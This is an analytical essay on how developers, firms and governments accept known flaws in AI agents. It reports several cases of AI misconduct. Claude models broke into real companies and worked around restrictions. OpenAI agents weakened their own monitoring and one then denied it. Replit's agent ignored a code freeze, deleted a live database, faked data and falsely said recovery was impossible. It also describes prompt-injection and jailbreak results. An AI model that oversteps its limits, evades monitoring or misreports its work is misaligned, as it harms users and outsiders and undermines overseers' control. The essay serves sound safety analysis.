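Suppose there are five developers, each with an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe by losing control of a model. The total risk is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9% a year. If one developer stops, the total falls to 3.9%, so each developer's marginal risk is almost its full 1%. Now suppose the danger is instead a criminal who wants an AI model's help, and all five models are equally useful. If one developer refuses, the criminal can go to another, so each developer's marginal risk is close to zero even if the absolute risk is high.

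The existence of rivals is therefore a much better excuse for misuse than for misalignment. A break-in by Claude adds to any by OpenAI's models rather than replacing them. Anthropic could answer that a safer competitor influences the others, but that is an argument about benefits and needs its own evidence.

Each company's marginal figure can also look harmless while the total becomes intolerable. The obvious remedy is for developers to slow down together, and on 31 August Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way to do so as soon as possible. The call is consistent with Anthropic's argument, but it also lets the company continue at full speed until there is an agreement.

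Mowshowitz can see both sides of the cost-benefit case and writes that Anthropic "cannot be objective" about it. The mail company addressed the same problem by having an independent colleague criticise its case. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, could request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in its argument but couldn't check whether the facts behind it were true. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing,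 and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

Anthropic gave METR much wider access for a separate investigation of the break-ins. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. The first agreement ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it.

### Would Anthropic notice?

Mowshowitz's best objection is to Anthropic's argument that serious misalignment would probably have come to its attention. Anthropic found the break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The search was not hard, since Anthropic needed about a day to find three incidents, but nobody had done it earlier, even though the oldest incident dated from April. Mowshowitz overstates the case when he writes that the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, because that is the number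 of runs in which they could have had it, but his objection doesn't depend on that figure.

Other failures in the August report support him. In one case, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers that held very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, which worked without permission checks, and somebody noticed only because it had deleted other users' jobs. In another, conversations with about 50,000 people on human-feedback platforms ran for nearly a year without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that this increased real-world risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But it has raised its February rating for that category from very low to low, and now thinks other such gaps are more likely to exist.

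He also objects to how narrowly Anthropic defines the danger. The August report excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, whereas the equivalent section in February included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. Most of the eight routes require a model to do damage deliberately, but the summer's events mostly involved models that did damage while pursuing something else. He sees the same problem in the claim that the eight routes are representative. Anthropic chose those routes and prepared for each, so its confidence about them is little reason for confidence about a ninth.

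Mowshowitz is least convinced by the treatment of hidden flaws. Anthropic is somewhat reassured if misalignment appears only in particular contexts. Mowshowitz objects that one such context might be when a model is confident that nobody is testing it, which would be worse than misalignment that appears everywhere. He also rejects the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to contain pervasive misalignment that the company had missed, because, he argues, missing it would mean the company's monitors had already failed.

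Even so, he agrees with Anthropic on many points. He thinks that pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely at present, and that a near-term catastrophe is unlikely, though less unlikely than people would like to think. He rates the overall risk as at least low and leans towards medium. He became more worried because he had expected stronger arguments, but he still considers the report a moderately positive sign because Anthropic disclosed mistakes it could have kept quiet.

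In practice, Anthropic has most clearly accepted the objection about detection, because much of what it did next was to monitor its models more closely. It has not answered the objection about the eight routes, and monitoring would not answer it.

### What Anthropic paused and how it resumed

On 31 August, Anthropic set out its pauses, some of which predate the break-ins. In April its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and about 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy.

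| Work | Length of the pause | Condition for resuming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to the environments used in training | About a month from April | The company certifies each repaired environment again |
| Most new product features | From the spring; most teams had finished by early summer | Each team meets strict exit criteria for its security work |
| Internal cyber evaluations | Brief, from late July | Live monitoring that can block an action, and stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
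| Outside partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models | From late July; running again by 31 August | Partners follow new rules on isolation, scope and monitoring |
| Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Live monitoring, and for some a manual review or an improved monitor |

The new rules for partners are specific enough for other organisations to borrow. Tests run without internet access by default. Before each test, the partner verifies this and confirms that the exercise can be solved, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to try to leave the test environment. Prompts must say what the model may not do, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than just claim that it has no access. A monitor that knows the permitted scope ends any run that goes outside it.

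Anthropic paused the activities closest to the incidents, but the post lists no pause in employees' everyday use of agents. The company instead extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of the agent use not yet covered, and it continued to depend on its models.

Nearly all the conditions concern the model's surroundings. To test whether the models themselves had improved, Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulations. In one simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic calls these rates concerning but is unsure what they mean. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

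If the true rate in such situations were 30%, ten independent runs would have a 97% chance of producing at least one harmful action. Anthropic repeats its evaluations thousands of times, so the improvement in the models is not enough to make resuming the evaluations safe. The company could reasonably resume them only if the isolation and the monitors work.

It therefore tested whether its safeguards would have stopped the three July incidents. The new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The cyber safeguards that customers get with Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the action filter in Claude Code's Auto Mode would have blocked two. But new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because they accepted Mythos 5's mistaken claim that everything was simulated.

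These results are encouraging for most customers, who use Claude with safeguards that the test models lacked. Few of them tell it to attack anything. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but it had expected roughly the same of its evaluations. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe because none combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

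On 9 October, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. At least one case dated from July, before the August safeguards, so the disclosure does not prove that those safeguards had failed. The wider suspension puts safety first for now, but tests without live internet access are a less reliable guide to how an agent will behave online. In July, Anthropic had called for a debate about how to weigh the realism of such tests against the danger.

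### OpenAI's incidents

OpenAI relies on its own agents in much the same way. The break-in at Hugging Face was an early sign of how widespread the problem was. Anthropic published its own cases nine days later, becoming the second large developer in a month to disclose such an incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*).

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The total can't show whether OpenAI's agents behave worse than Anthropic's, because the two companies may differ in how hard they look for such cases and which ones they publish.

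In one of the most serious cases, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal in June belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". Both judgements can be right, because an organisation that learns of a breach three months late has lost the chance to limit the damage, even if little damage followed.

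Anthropic has a similar weakness. It notified victims within days of finding its incidents, but it took about seven months to find the January one. The delay that matters to the people affected is the time between the breach and the warning.

On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight or conceal evidence in its agents' four break-ins, so the OpenAI cases are worse in that respect. In Anthropic's formula, an agent that weakens its monitor increases the share of harm that goes unmitigated for every other flaw. Weaker monitoring also undermines the argument that repeated misbehaviour will eventually be caught.

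OpenAI said that this might be "benign" over-persistence, with the agents only trying too hard to finish their work, but that it had no satisfying explanation. A benign motive would make deliberate sabotage less likely, but it wouldn't make the monitor more reliable. A company that can't explain the behaviour can't predict which instruction an agent will next treat as permission, so it should keep monitoring controls where no agent can change them.

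## How businesses and governments have decided as users

Customers who learn that an AI system is flawed can limit its permissions, switch suppliers or stop using it, but only the developer can retrain the model. In 2025 and 2026, a software founder, the US Defense Department, several large American companies and many office workers all went ahead with systems whose flaws were already public. Of these users, only the founder both made the decision himself and suffered most of the loss.

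### The agent that deleted its customer's database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies. In July 2025 he used Replit's AI agent to try to make a commercial app by vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary language and leaving the agent to write it. On 17 July, his eighth day, Lemkin posted that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He kept using the agent, and by the next day it had deleted his live database, which held about 1,200 records on executives and as many on companies.

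Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters. An order in a prompt influences what a model does but doesn't remove its access. The agent could reach the live data because Replit then used a single database for both development and real customers.

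Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported that the agent also wrongly told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, which he recovered by hand. The agent said it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, as Anthropic found a year later with Claude.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). He announced several changes within days.

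| Problem in July 2025 | Replit's change | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent could write to the live database | Separate databases for development and live use | Changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the customer publishes |
| The agent wrongly denied that recovery was possible | One-click restore, and access to Replit's own documentation | The agent can still be wrong, so customers need to know how to restore data without it |
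| The agent ignored the code freeze | A mode in which it can only discuss and plan | SaaStr doubted that this truly enforces a freeze |

The first change helps most because it works even when the agent disobeys. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can currently read a copy of the live database but can't modify the original. When a customer publishes an update, Replit flags any change that could remove data and applies it only after the customer approves. This is a compensating control because it doesn't make the agent more obedient. The documentation describes the limit for databases that Replit manages, so customers who connect an outside database shouldn't assume it applies there.

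After the deletion, Lemkin asked on X "how could anyone on planet earth use it in production", but he was soon doing so himself. By late 2025 he had built more than ten live apps with Replit's agent, and people had used them over 750,000 times, according to SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team* (2025). In 2026 his company used three full-time employees and a fleet of agents to run a conference for 10,000 people. Two of the agents, one for marketing and one for looking after sponsors, added about $257 a month to its Replit bill. SaaStr compares this with the $140,000 that a mediocre marketing manager would want.

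The comparison leaves out the hours staff spend directing and correcting the agents. SaaStr also hosts Replit's executives at its events and has a reputation to maintain as a company that runs on agents. But even if supervision took half of one manager's year, the two agents would be much cheaper.

Lemkin's main safeguard is to distrust what the agents tell him. When he asked the marketing agent why few investors had registered for the conference, it first replied that attendance was great and investigated only after he pushed back. SaaStr's *A Deep Dive with the Replit Team on Our Agents* advises companies to spend 30 days checking every output before it goes out, and to fix the process behind each mistake. That is sensible for marketing emails, where a person can see what is wrong, but it would not have saved the database, because the agent deleted it without submitting the change for review.

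SaaStr has since given the marketing agent finance work too. According to SaaStr's *We Added Too Many Guardrails and Broke Our Own Agent*, the company had planned a separate finance agent with tighter guardrails because the data was more sensitive. A colleague instead built the finance functions into the marketing agent, which already had the company's sales records and other context. This is convenient, but an agent that writes to thousands of outsiders now also handles the company's finances. If it also reads their replies, it has all three of the properties that an agent should not combine under Meta's Rule of Two.

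The episode did Replit little lasting damage. In March 2026 investors valued the company at $9 billion, three times its previous valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026).

Replit separated its databases, but this did not protect companies using other products. Nine months later, in April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, and the same command wiped the backups held by PocketOS's cloud provider, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS eventually got the data back, but the outage lasted more than 30 hours and brought some of its clients' businesses to a halt, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered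 AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had disrupted a cloud service for 13 hours. Amazon disputed that AI was the cause, blaming a misconfigured role and saying that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the British accountants' body, recounts both sides. Amazon may well be right about the cause, but the remedy in either case is least privilege, which means giving a tool only the access it needs.

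### AI browsers and the advice to block them

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages, fill in forms and act on sites where the user has logged in. Perplexity released Comet in July 2025 and OpenAI released Atlas that October, according to Forcepoint's *Gartner Recommends Blocking AI Browsers*. These browsers have all three parts of the lethal trifecta by design, since they read text written by strangers, see private data and can send information out.

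The vendors knew about prompt injection when they launched. The day after Atlas came out, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was still an unsolved problem. OpenAI released the browser with warnings and some limits, and let Enterprise customers use it only if an administrator switched it on. For everyone else, the person installing the browser made that decision.

In December 2025 Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for now. Its report, quoted in APH Networks' *Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'*, called them "too risky for general adoption by most organizations". Gartner objected in particular to default settings that put convenience ahead of security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, it was also concerned that hidden instructions could hijack the agent, a fake site could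 collect the user's passwords, and the agent could reason badly and make a wrong purchase. Employees could also have the browser complete their security training for them.

A spending limit deals with wrong purchases, and a manager can deal with the skipped training, but hijacking justified a block because no setting removes it. Gartner still allowed a company to approve an AI browser after a rigorous risk assessment if it also set rules on use, limited the agent's privileges and monitored what it did, according to Particle News' *Gartner Urges CISOs to Block AI Browsers Over Security Risks*.

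The benefit of an AI browser is modest and has hardly been measured. It saves its user some searching, typing and form-filling. For most office jobs, that is worth far less than the clerical work the mail agent does, and a chatbot that can't act on a logged-in account can provide much of it.

The attacks succeed less often than when Gartner wrote, but they could still put an organisation with many users at risk. With Anthropic's safeguards, attacks on the browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. If 200 employees' agents each opened the same hostile page once, and the attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 63% chance of hijacking at least one agent.

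By October 2026 security companies were selling ways to control AI browsers as well as to block them. *10 Browser Security Vendors Making Moves In 2026* (Alspach, 2026) lists CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Microsoft and Google among those making a push in browser security that year. A company that blocks a browser doesn't need much software to supervise it, so the vendors evidently expect many customers to allow AI browsers under restrictions. This is evidence of what sellers expect, not of what companies' rules contain, and the products also guard against older threats such as malicious plug-ins.

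Staff may not follow an organisation's rules on AI. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a survey in which two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using AI tools that their employer had banned. The figure covers AI tools in general, and it may count someone who broke the rule once the same as someone who breaks it daily. But if even a third of a 300-person company ignored a ban on AI browsers, 100 people would be using them where the security team couldn't see.

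Restrictions can have the same effect if they go too far. Gibbons (2026), in *Your sanctioned AI is dumber than the one your staff use*, argues that companies often strip the context, memory and tools from an approved AI product, which makes it perform badly and drives staff back to unapproved ones. He advises boards on AI adoption, so he has a financial interest in companies using more of it. His argument is still a reason to offer a decent alternative when blocking a tool. A company could, for example, allow staff to use an AI browser for research in a separate profile with no saved passwords and no access to company accounts, which would leave little for a hostile page to steal.

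### Grok in the US Defense Department

In early July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and praised Hitler. Within a week, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts for three other developers. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Grok gave out misinformation and antisemitic answers, and that the department had awarded the contract "under questionable circumstances", according to DefenseScoop.

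Grok failed publicly again around the new year, when it produced sexualised images of real people, including children, at users' request. On 12 January 2026, days into that controversy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join Google's Gemini on the department's network (BGR, *The Pentagon Is Integrating Elon Musk's Grok AI Days After Huge Controversy*, 2026). Grok's flaws were known before both the contract and the announcement.

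Hegseth wanted the world's leading models on every unclassified and classified network in the department, and called the change "long overdue", according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth to partner with Musk’s Grok for ‘AI exploitation’ in Pentagon* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that it was part of a wider effort to feed as much military data as possible into AI. On the same day, the department launched a strategy to secure American dominance in military AI. If rival forces gain an advantage by adopting AI quickly, a slow review is also risky. Having several suppliers lets the department compare their models' answers and drop a supplier without losing the service.

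None of this explains why Grok had to be among the models. The case for including it depends partly on how far its public failures carry over to military work. The image scandal has little direct bearing on an officer who wants a summary of supply reports, but it is some evidence of how carefully xAI tests its products before release, since the company had been through a similar embarrassment six months earlier.

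Members of Congress made both kinds of objection. In a letter of 9 February published by the Office of Senator Jon Ossoff (2026), six Democratic senators asked about Grok's record of Holocaust denial, racism and deepfake pornography. The next month, Senator Elizabeth Warren focused on security, writing that Grok could leak classified information to adversaries, could be manipulated using biased or inaccurate data, and might lack critical controls, according to *Warren demands Hegseth share information about xAI's access to classified networks* (Perlo, 2026).

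Warren's objections are the stronger ones because they concern what an enemy could do. Several federal agencies, as well as the opposition, had raised concerns about Grok, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026), which relied on press reports. One was the National Security Agency, whose work includes protecting classified systems.

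The department's visible safeguard is GenAI.mil, the website through which staff use the models. The department opened it in December 2025 with a special version of Gemini cleared for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the department had added versions of Grok and ChatGPT by early September 2026. This kind of clearance covers how a system stores and transmits data, not whether the model resists hostile text or gives sound advice.

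A closed network keeps most outsiders' messages away from the model and limits where leaked data can go. But the department said in December 2025 that Grok would also give its staff real-time insights from X. Anyone can post on X, so that feature would bring outsiders' text into a system that holds military data.

The public can't see how the department weighed these points. Even Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, had to ask for a copy of the agreement with xAI, according to *xAI's Grok Poses Serious Risks to Military, Warren Tells Hegseth* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The federal rules that require public summaries of waivers do not cover national security systems. The department announced agreements with AI companies for its classified networks on 1 May, and Warren wrote to it again about its AI contracts on 2 July (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

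There may be a good classified assessment behind the decision, but the department has publicly described only the benefit. A reader can't tell which risks Hegseth accepted, what he told the agencies that objected, or what would make him withdraw the model.

### Chinese models in American products

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Many of the best come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. An American company that runs one of these Chinese models itself doesn't have to send data to China, but it still gets whatever weaknesses the developer left in the model.

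By September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government agency NIST, had measured some of those weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. It gave agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions where they would encounter them. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

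CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, but bias is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The evaluation is a weaker guide to other developers' models. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which the evaluation did not include. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, reportedly built its own model on a Chinese one, according to MeriTalk's *Congress opens inquiry into Chinese AI and data security concerns*. Further training can make a model more or less resistant to attack, so both companies would have needed to run their own tests.

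Chesky called Qwen "fast and cheap". Price is the usual argument for these models, but CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar results. A model priced lower per word can still cost more per task if it needs more words or more attempts. Open weights also let a company adapt the model to its own work, and no supplier can withdraw it as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

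Whether the savings justify the weakness depends on what a hijacked model could do. If the mail company switched to a free model that failed 12 times as often, and kept the same safeguards, its expected loss would rise from about $100,000 a year to $1.2m. It would save at most the $60,000 it pays its supplier. The same model would be a reasonable choice for sorting restaurant reviews if it had no access to private data and could not send or change anything.

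In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an investigation into Airbnb and Anysphere. They asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they had chosen them and what contact they had had with the developers (Nextgov, *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026). They accused both companies of threatening "critical infrastructure Americans use every day" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026).

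By the end of July, Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar had softened their tone. They described their discussions with the two companies as productive (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks*, 2026). In a letter to a third company, DoorDash, they recognised that businesses may choose Chinese models for their capability, lower cost and room for customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). They now proposed safeguards for sensitive and high-risk uses, and better American open models, according to Eastern Mirror's *American company faces China AI scrutiny*.

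The investigation combines several complaints. The chairmen accuse Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of rivals' models without permission, a practice called distillation. They warn that a distilled model may lack the original's safeguards. Missing safeguards would concern the user, while the alleged theft concerns the developers and dependence on China concerns the government. A company deciding whether to keep Qwen should pay most attention to the measured weaknesses, because they can harm its customers regardless of relations between the US and China.

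### Organisations that wait or refuse

Cybersecurity teams are among the most reluctant adopters of AI agents. Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, reports on a survey of these teams that the security company Flashpoint published on 13 October 2026. It found that 25% were actively using AI agents in their defences. Most of the rest were testing or considering them, with 20% running closed pilots and 35% considering adoption within one to two years. The remaining 20% had no plans to adopt them.

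One respondent worried that an agent that is "confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow", and others mentioned data leaks, auditing, regulation and cost. Using agents for security work is also risky because much of what they read, such as suspicious emails and traffic, comes from attackers. Teams that do use agents have them rank alerts and block internet addresses. An attacker who could influence those decisions might hide an important alert or block a genuine customer.

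Waiting is also risky for these teams because attackers are already using AI. Half of the respondents expected bigger budgets over the next year and none expected a cut, so a lack of money did not cause their caution.

McDonald's began testing automated order-taking at its drive-throughs with IBM in 2021 and ended the trial in 2024, after customers had posted about bacon-topped ice cream and hundreds of unwanted chicken nuggets. ICAEW includes the case among its warnings about agents, although the mistakes were ordinary errors. Stopping was easy because the mistakes were obvious and cost little, and McDonald's still had staff who could take orders.

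Boards often hear that holding back on AI is dangerous. In a survey for the third quarter of 2026, Gartner (2026) found that displacement by competitors using AI and miscalculating AI strategy had both entered the top five emerging risks for companies. Miscalculating can mean moving too fast or too slowly. The survey measures what executives fear, not whether cautious companies have lost business.

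### Who decided and who bore the harm

| Case | Who decided | How explicit the decision was | Who bears a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit's agent at SaaStr | The founder | Explicit and public, after the deletion | SaaStr, and now also the people whose details its agents hold |
| AI browsers | The security team, or each employee where no rule exists or staff ignore it | Often made by default | The employer and anyone whose data is open in the browser |
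| Grok in the Defense Department | The Defense Secretary | Explicit, but the terms are not public | Service members and people affected by military decisions |
| Chinese open-weight models | Each company that builds on them | Explicit as a choice of supplier; the risk acceptance, if any, is private | The companies and their users |
| Agents in security teams | Mostly the teams themselves | Mostly a choice to wait | The employer, whether an agent errs or an attack gets through |

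Lemkin's decision to return to Replit was the clearest and the easiest to defend. He had seen the worst the agent could do, the loss had been mainly his own, and Replit had removed the agent's access to live data before he returned. PocketOS's clients had no such choice, because they had bought rental software and many of them probably did not know that an AI agent could reach their records. People who use Cursor or book a room through Airbnb are in much the same position, because they may not know which model the product uses.

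After the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Forrester's analysts drew attention to third parties that an agent can harm even though they have no contract with the company using it. That company's insurance may cover intrusions but not harm caused by its own agent overstepping its limits. Forrester's *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined “Responsible AI”* suggests deciding in advance who may approve an agent's actions, who can switch it off outside working hours, and who is liable to outsiders. Sinch's survey suggests that companies often withdraw agents, but withdrawing an agent does not help customers whose data has already leaked.

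An explicit decision can still be unsound. Hegseth announced his in a public speech, but outsiders have seen little evidence of how anyone weighed the risk. Congress at least knows whom to question about it, whereas a company whose employees adopted AI browsers one at a time has no equivalent decision-maker to question.

Many companies seem to have drifted into using AI agents. ICAEW cites a survey by Monte Carlo, which sells tools for monitoring data and AI, in which 64% of business leaders and engineers said their organisation had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared. It also cites Deloitte's finding that 85% of companies intend to deploy agents but only 21% have mature policies for governing them. Both firms sell help with the problem, and organisations that felt unprepared may still have been careful.

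Organisations that make no decision get the supplier's default settings. Replit's single database exposed every customer who hadn't asked about it, and Gartner's main complaint about AI browsers was that their defaults favoured convenience. Defaults can also protect customers who never consider the matter. When Replit separated its databases, it promised to move existing apps to the new arrangement automatically.

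## How accepting a flaw turns into habit

The mail company's first decision about its agent will probably be its most careful one. Ruth Adeyemi has an auditor's objection, an estimate of the worst loss and an expiry date to consider. By the eighth quarterly renewal, after two years without an incident, a much riskier agent may look ordinary to her. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has followed. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched a space shuttle with a flaw it had known about for years.

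### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. NASA became concerned about them in the late 1970s, according to Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster*. The gas eroded the rings on some flights, which the engineers had not expected.

Each time, NASA went through much the same steps. Engineers recorded the damage as a possible danger and analysed it. They applied a fix, such as a heat-resistant putty, and concluded that the joint could tolerate that much erosion. Managers then formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew and came back. When more damage appeared, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original expectation of no damage. The amount of damage NASA accepted therefore grew over the years, although nobody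 had ever chosen the final amount.

*System Effects*, Vaughan's chapter comparing the Challenger accident with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, explains why the evidence was less alarming at the time than it looks now. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the fix had worked. Some damage went beyond the accepted limits, but in such unusual conditions that engineers thought it unlikely to happen again. Other damage became so frequent that they took it as a sign the shuttle was performing as predicted.

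Vaughan had expected to find misconduct because the official report made her think of "amoral, calculating managers", she said in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In the archives she found that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and followed it consistently. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that no one was playing "Russian roulette". Following the rules made the problem worse, because staff believed that by obeying them all they had done everything possible for safety. NASA grounded the shuttle to repair a cracked fuel duct, which plainly threatened the vehicle, but kept flying with an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

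NASA's safety reviews did not stop this pattern. Before each launch, the project's findings went through four levels of formal, adversarial review. But the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for data, so they approved what the engineers had already accepted. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's structure obscured how serious the O-ring problem was, even though nobody hid it and everyone at the agency knew of it. The internal safety staff also relied on NASA for funding and could not run their own tests. The mail company's internal auditor would be in the same position if all the figures came from the customer service department. The auditor would need a budget to test the agent separately.

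On the eve of the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven people on board died. The engineers had lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe. That is hard to prove about conditions nobody has tried, so a sensible rule would have required proof that flying was safe.

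After the Challenger accident, NASA moved or retired the managers involved, reviewed its list of critical parts and tracked anomalies over time. But its new safety office never got the direct authority that investigators had recommended, and later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again. A run of successful flights also revived the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had come loose on earlier flights too. Days after the accident, the programme's manager said, "We were comfortable with it," and doubted that foam was the cause.

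The Columbia accident is weaker evidence for Vaughan's theory than it appears, because she worked for the board that investigated it, and the board's report used her concepts. Challenger and Columbia were also studied because they ended in disaster, and nobody has counted the organisations that accepted a similar anomaly and turned out to be right. Her account explains well how careful people can reach a bad decision, but a manager can't use it to estimate how often accepting an anomaly is a bad decision.

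### The same steps with an AI agent

The mail company could repeat NASA's mistake by gradually raising its limit of 20 messages an hour. Suppose the limit slows the agent on busy days, and at every renewal the department asks to raise it by a quarter. Each increase looks small compared with the current limit, and no leak has followed the previous one. The limit rises to 25, then 31, then 39. At $150,000 per letter, an hour of leaks would now cost $5.9m, which is more than Adeyemi is authorised to commit. After eight renewals the limit is 119 and an hour of leaks would cost nearly $18m, although she would surely have refused to go from 20 to 119 in one step.

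Security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in December 2025 that the AI industry was drifting in this way. Vendors warn in their documentation that outsiders can hijack an agent, and then ship it ready to use. OpenAI broadly did this when it launched Atlas, except for Enterprise customers. Willison (2025) quotes Rehberger in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* as saying that companies treat a model's output as reliable even though the model will not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, he argues, vendors and customers relax their precautions or drop human oversight. He says they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

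Deployers are worse off than NASA in one respect, because its engineers could inspect the O-rings for damage after a flight, while a company whose agent has never met a capable attacker has no damage to inspect. Attackers can also choose when to act. They may ignore an agent that only writes drafts and target it once it can send money, so a company may build up its confidence during years when nobody has tried to attack.

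Willison asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 made headlines, and Anthropic paused some work as a result. But no outsider had hijacked those models, so his question remains largely unanswered. Rehberger describes a tendency but does not measure it, and some of the customers who relaxed their precautions may have had good reason to.

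### Telling learning from drift

Good experience should sometimes make people less cautious, although to the people involved, justified confidence feels much like a gradual drift into accepting a flaw. A company that kept every precaution from its first week would waste money and staff attention on checks that no longer matter. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, is probably already too strict for some low-stakes agents. *Normalization of deviance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that "not all deviance is normalized deviance" and that an organisation without any slack is likely to fail from trying too hard.

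Two questions help to separate them. Could the evidence have shown the danger if it existed? And did the organisation change its standard openly?

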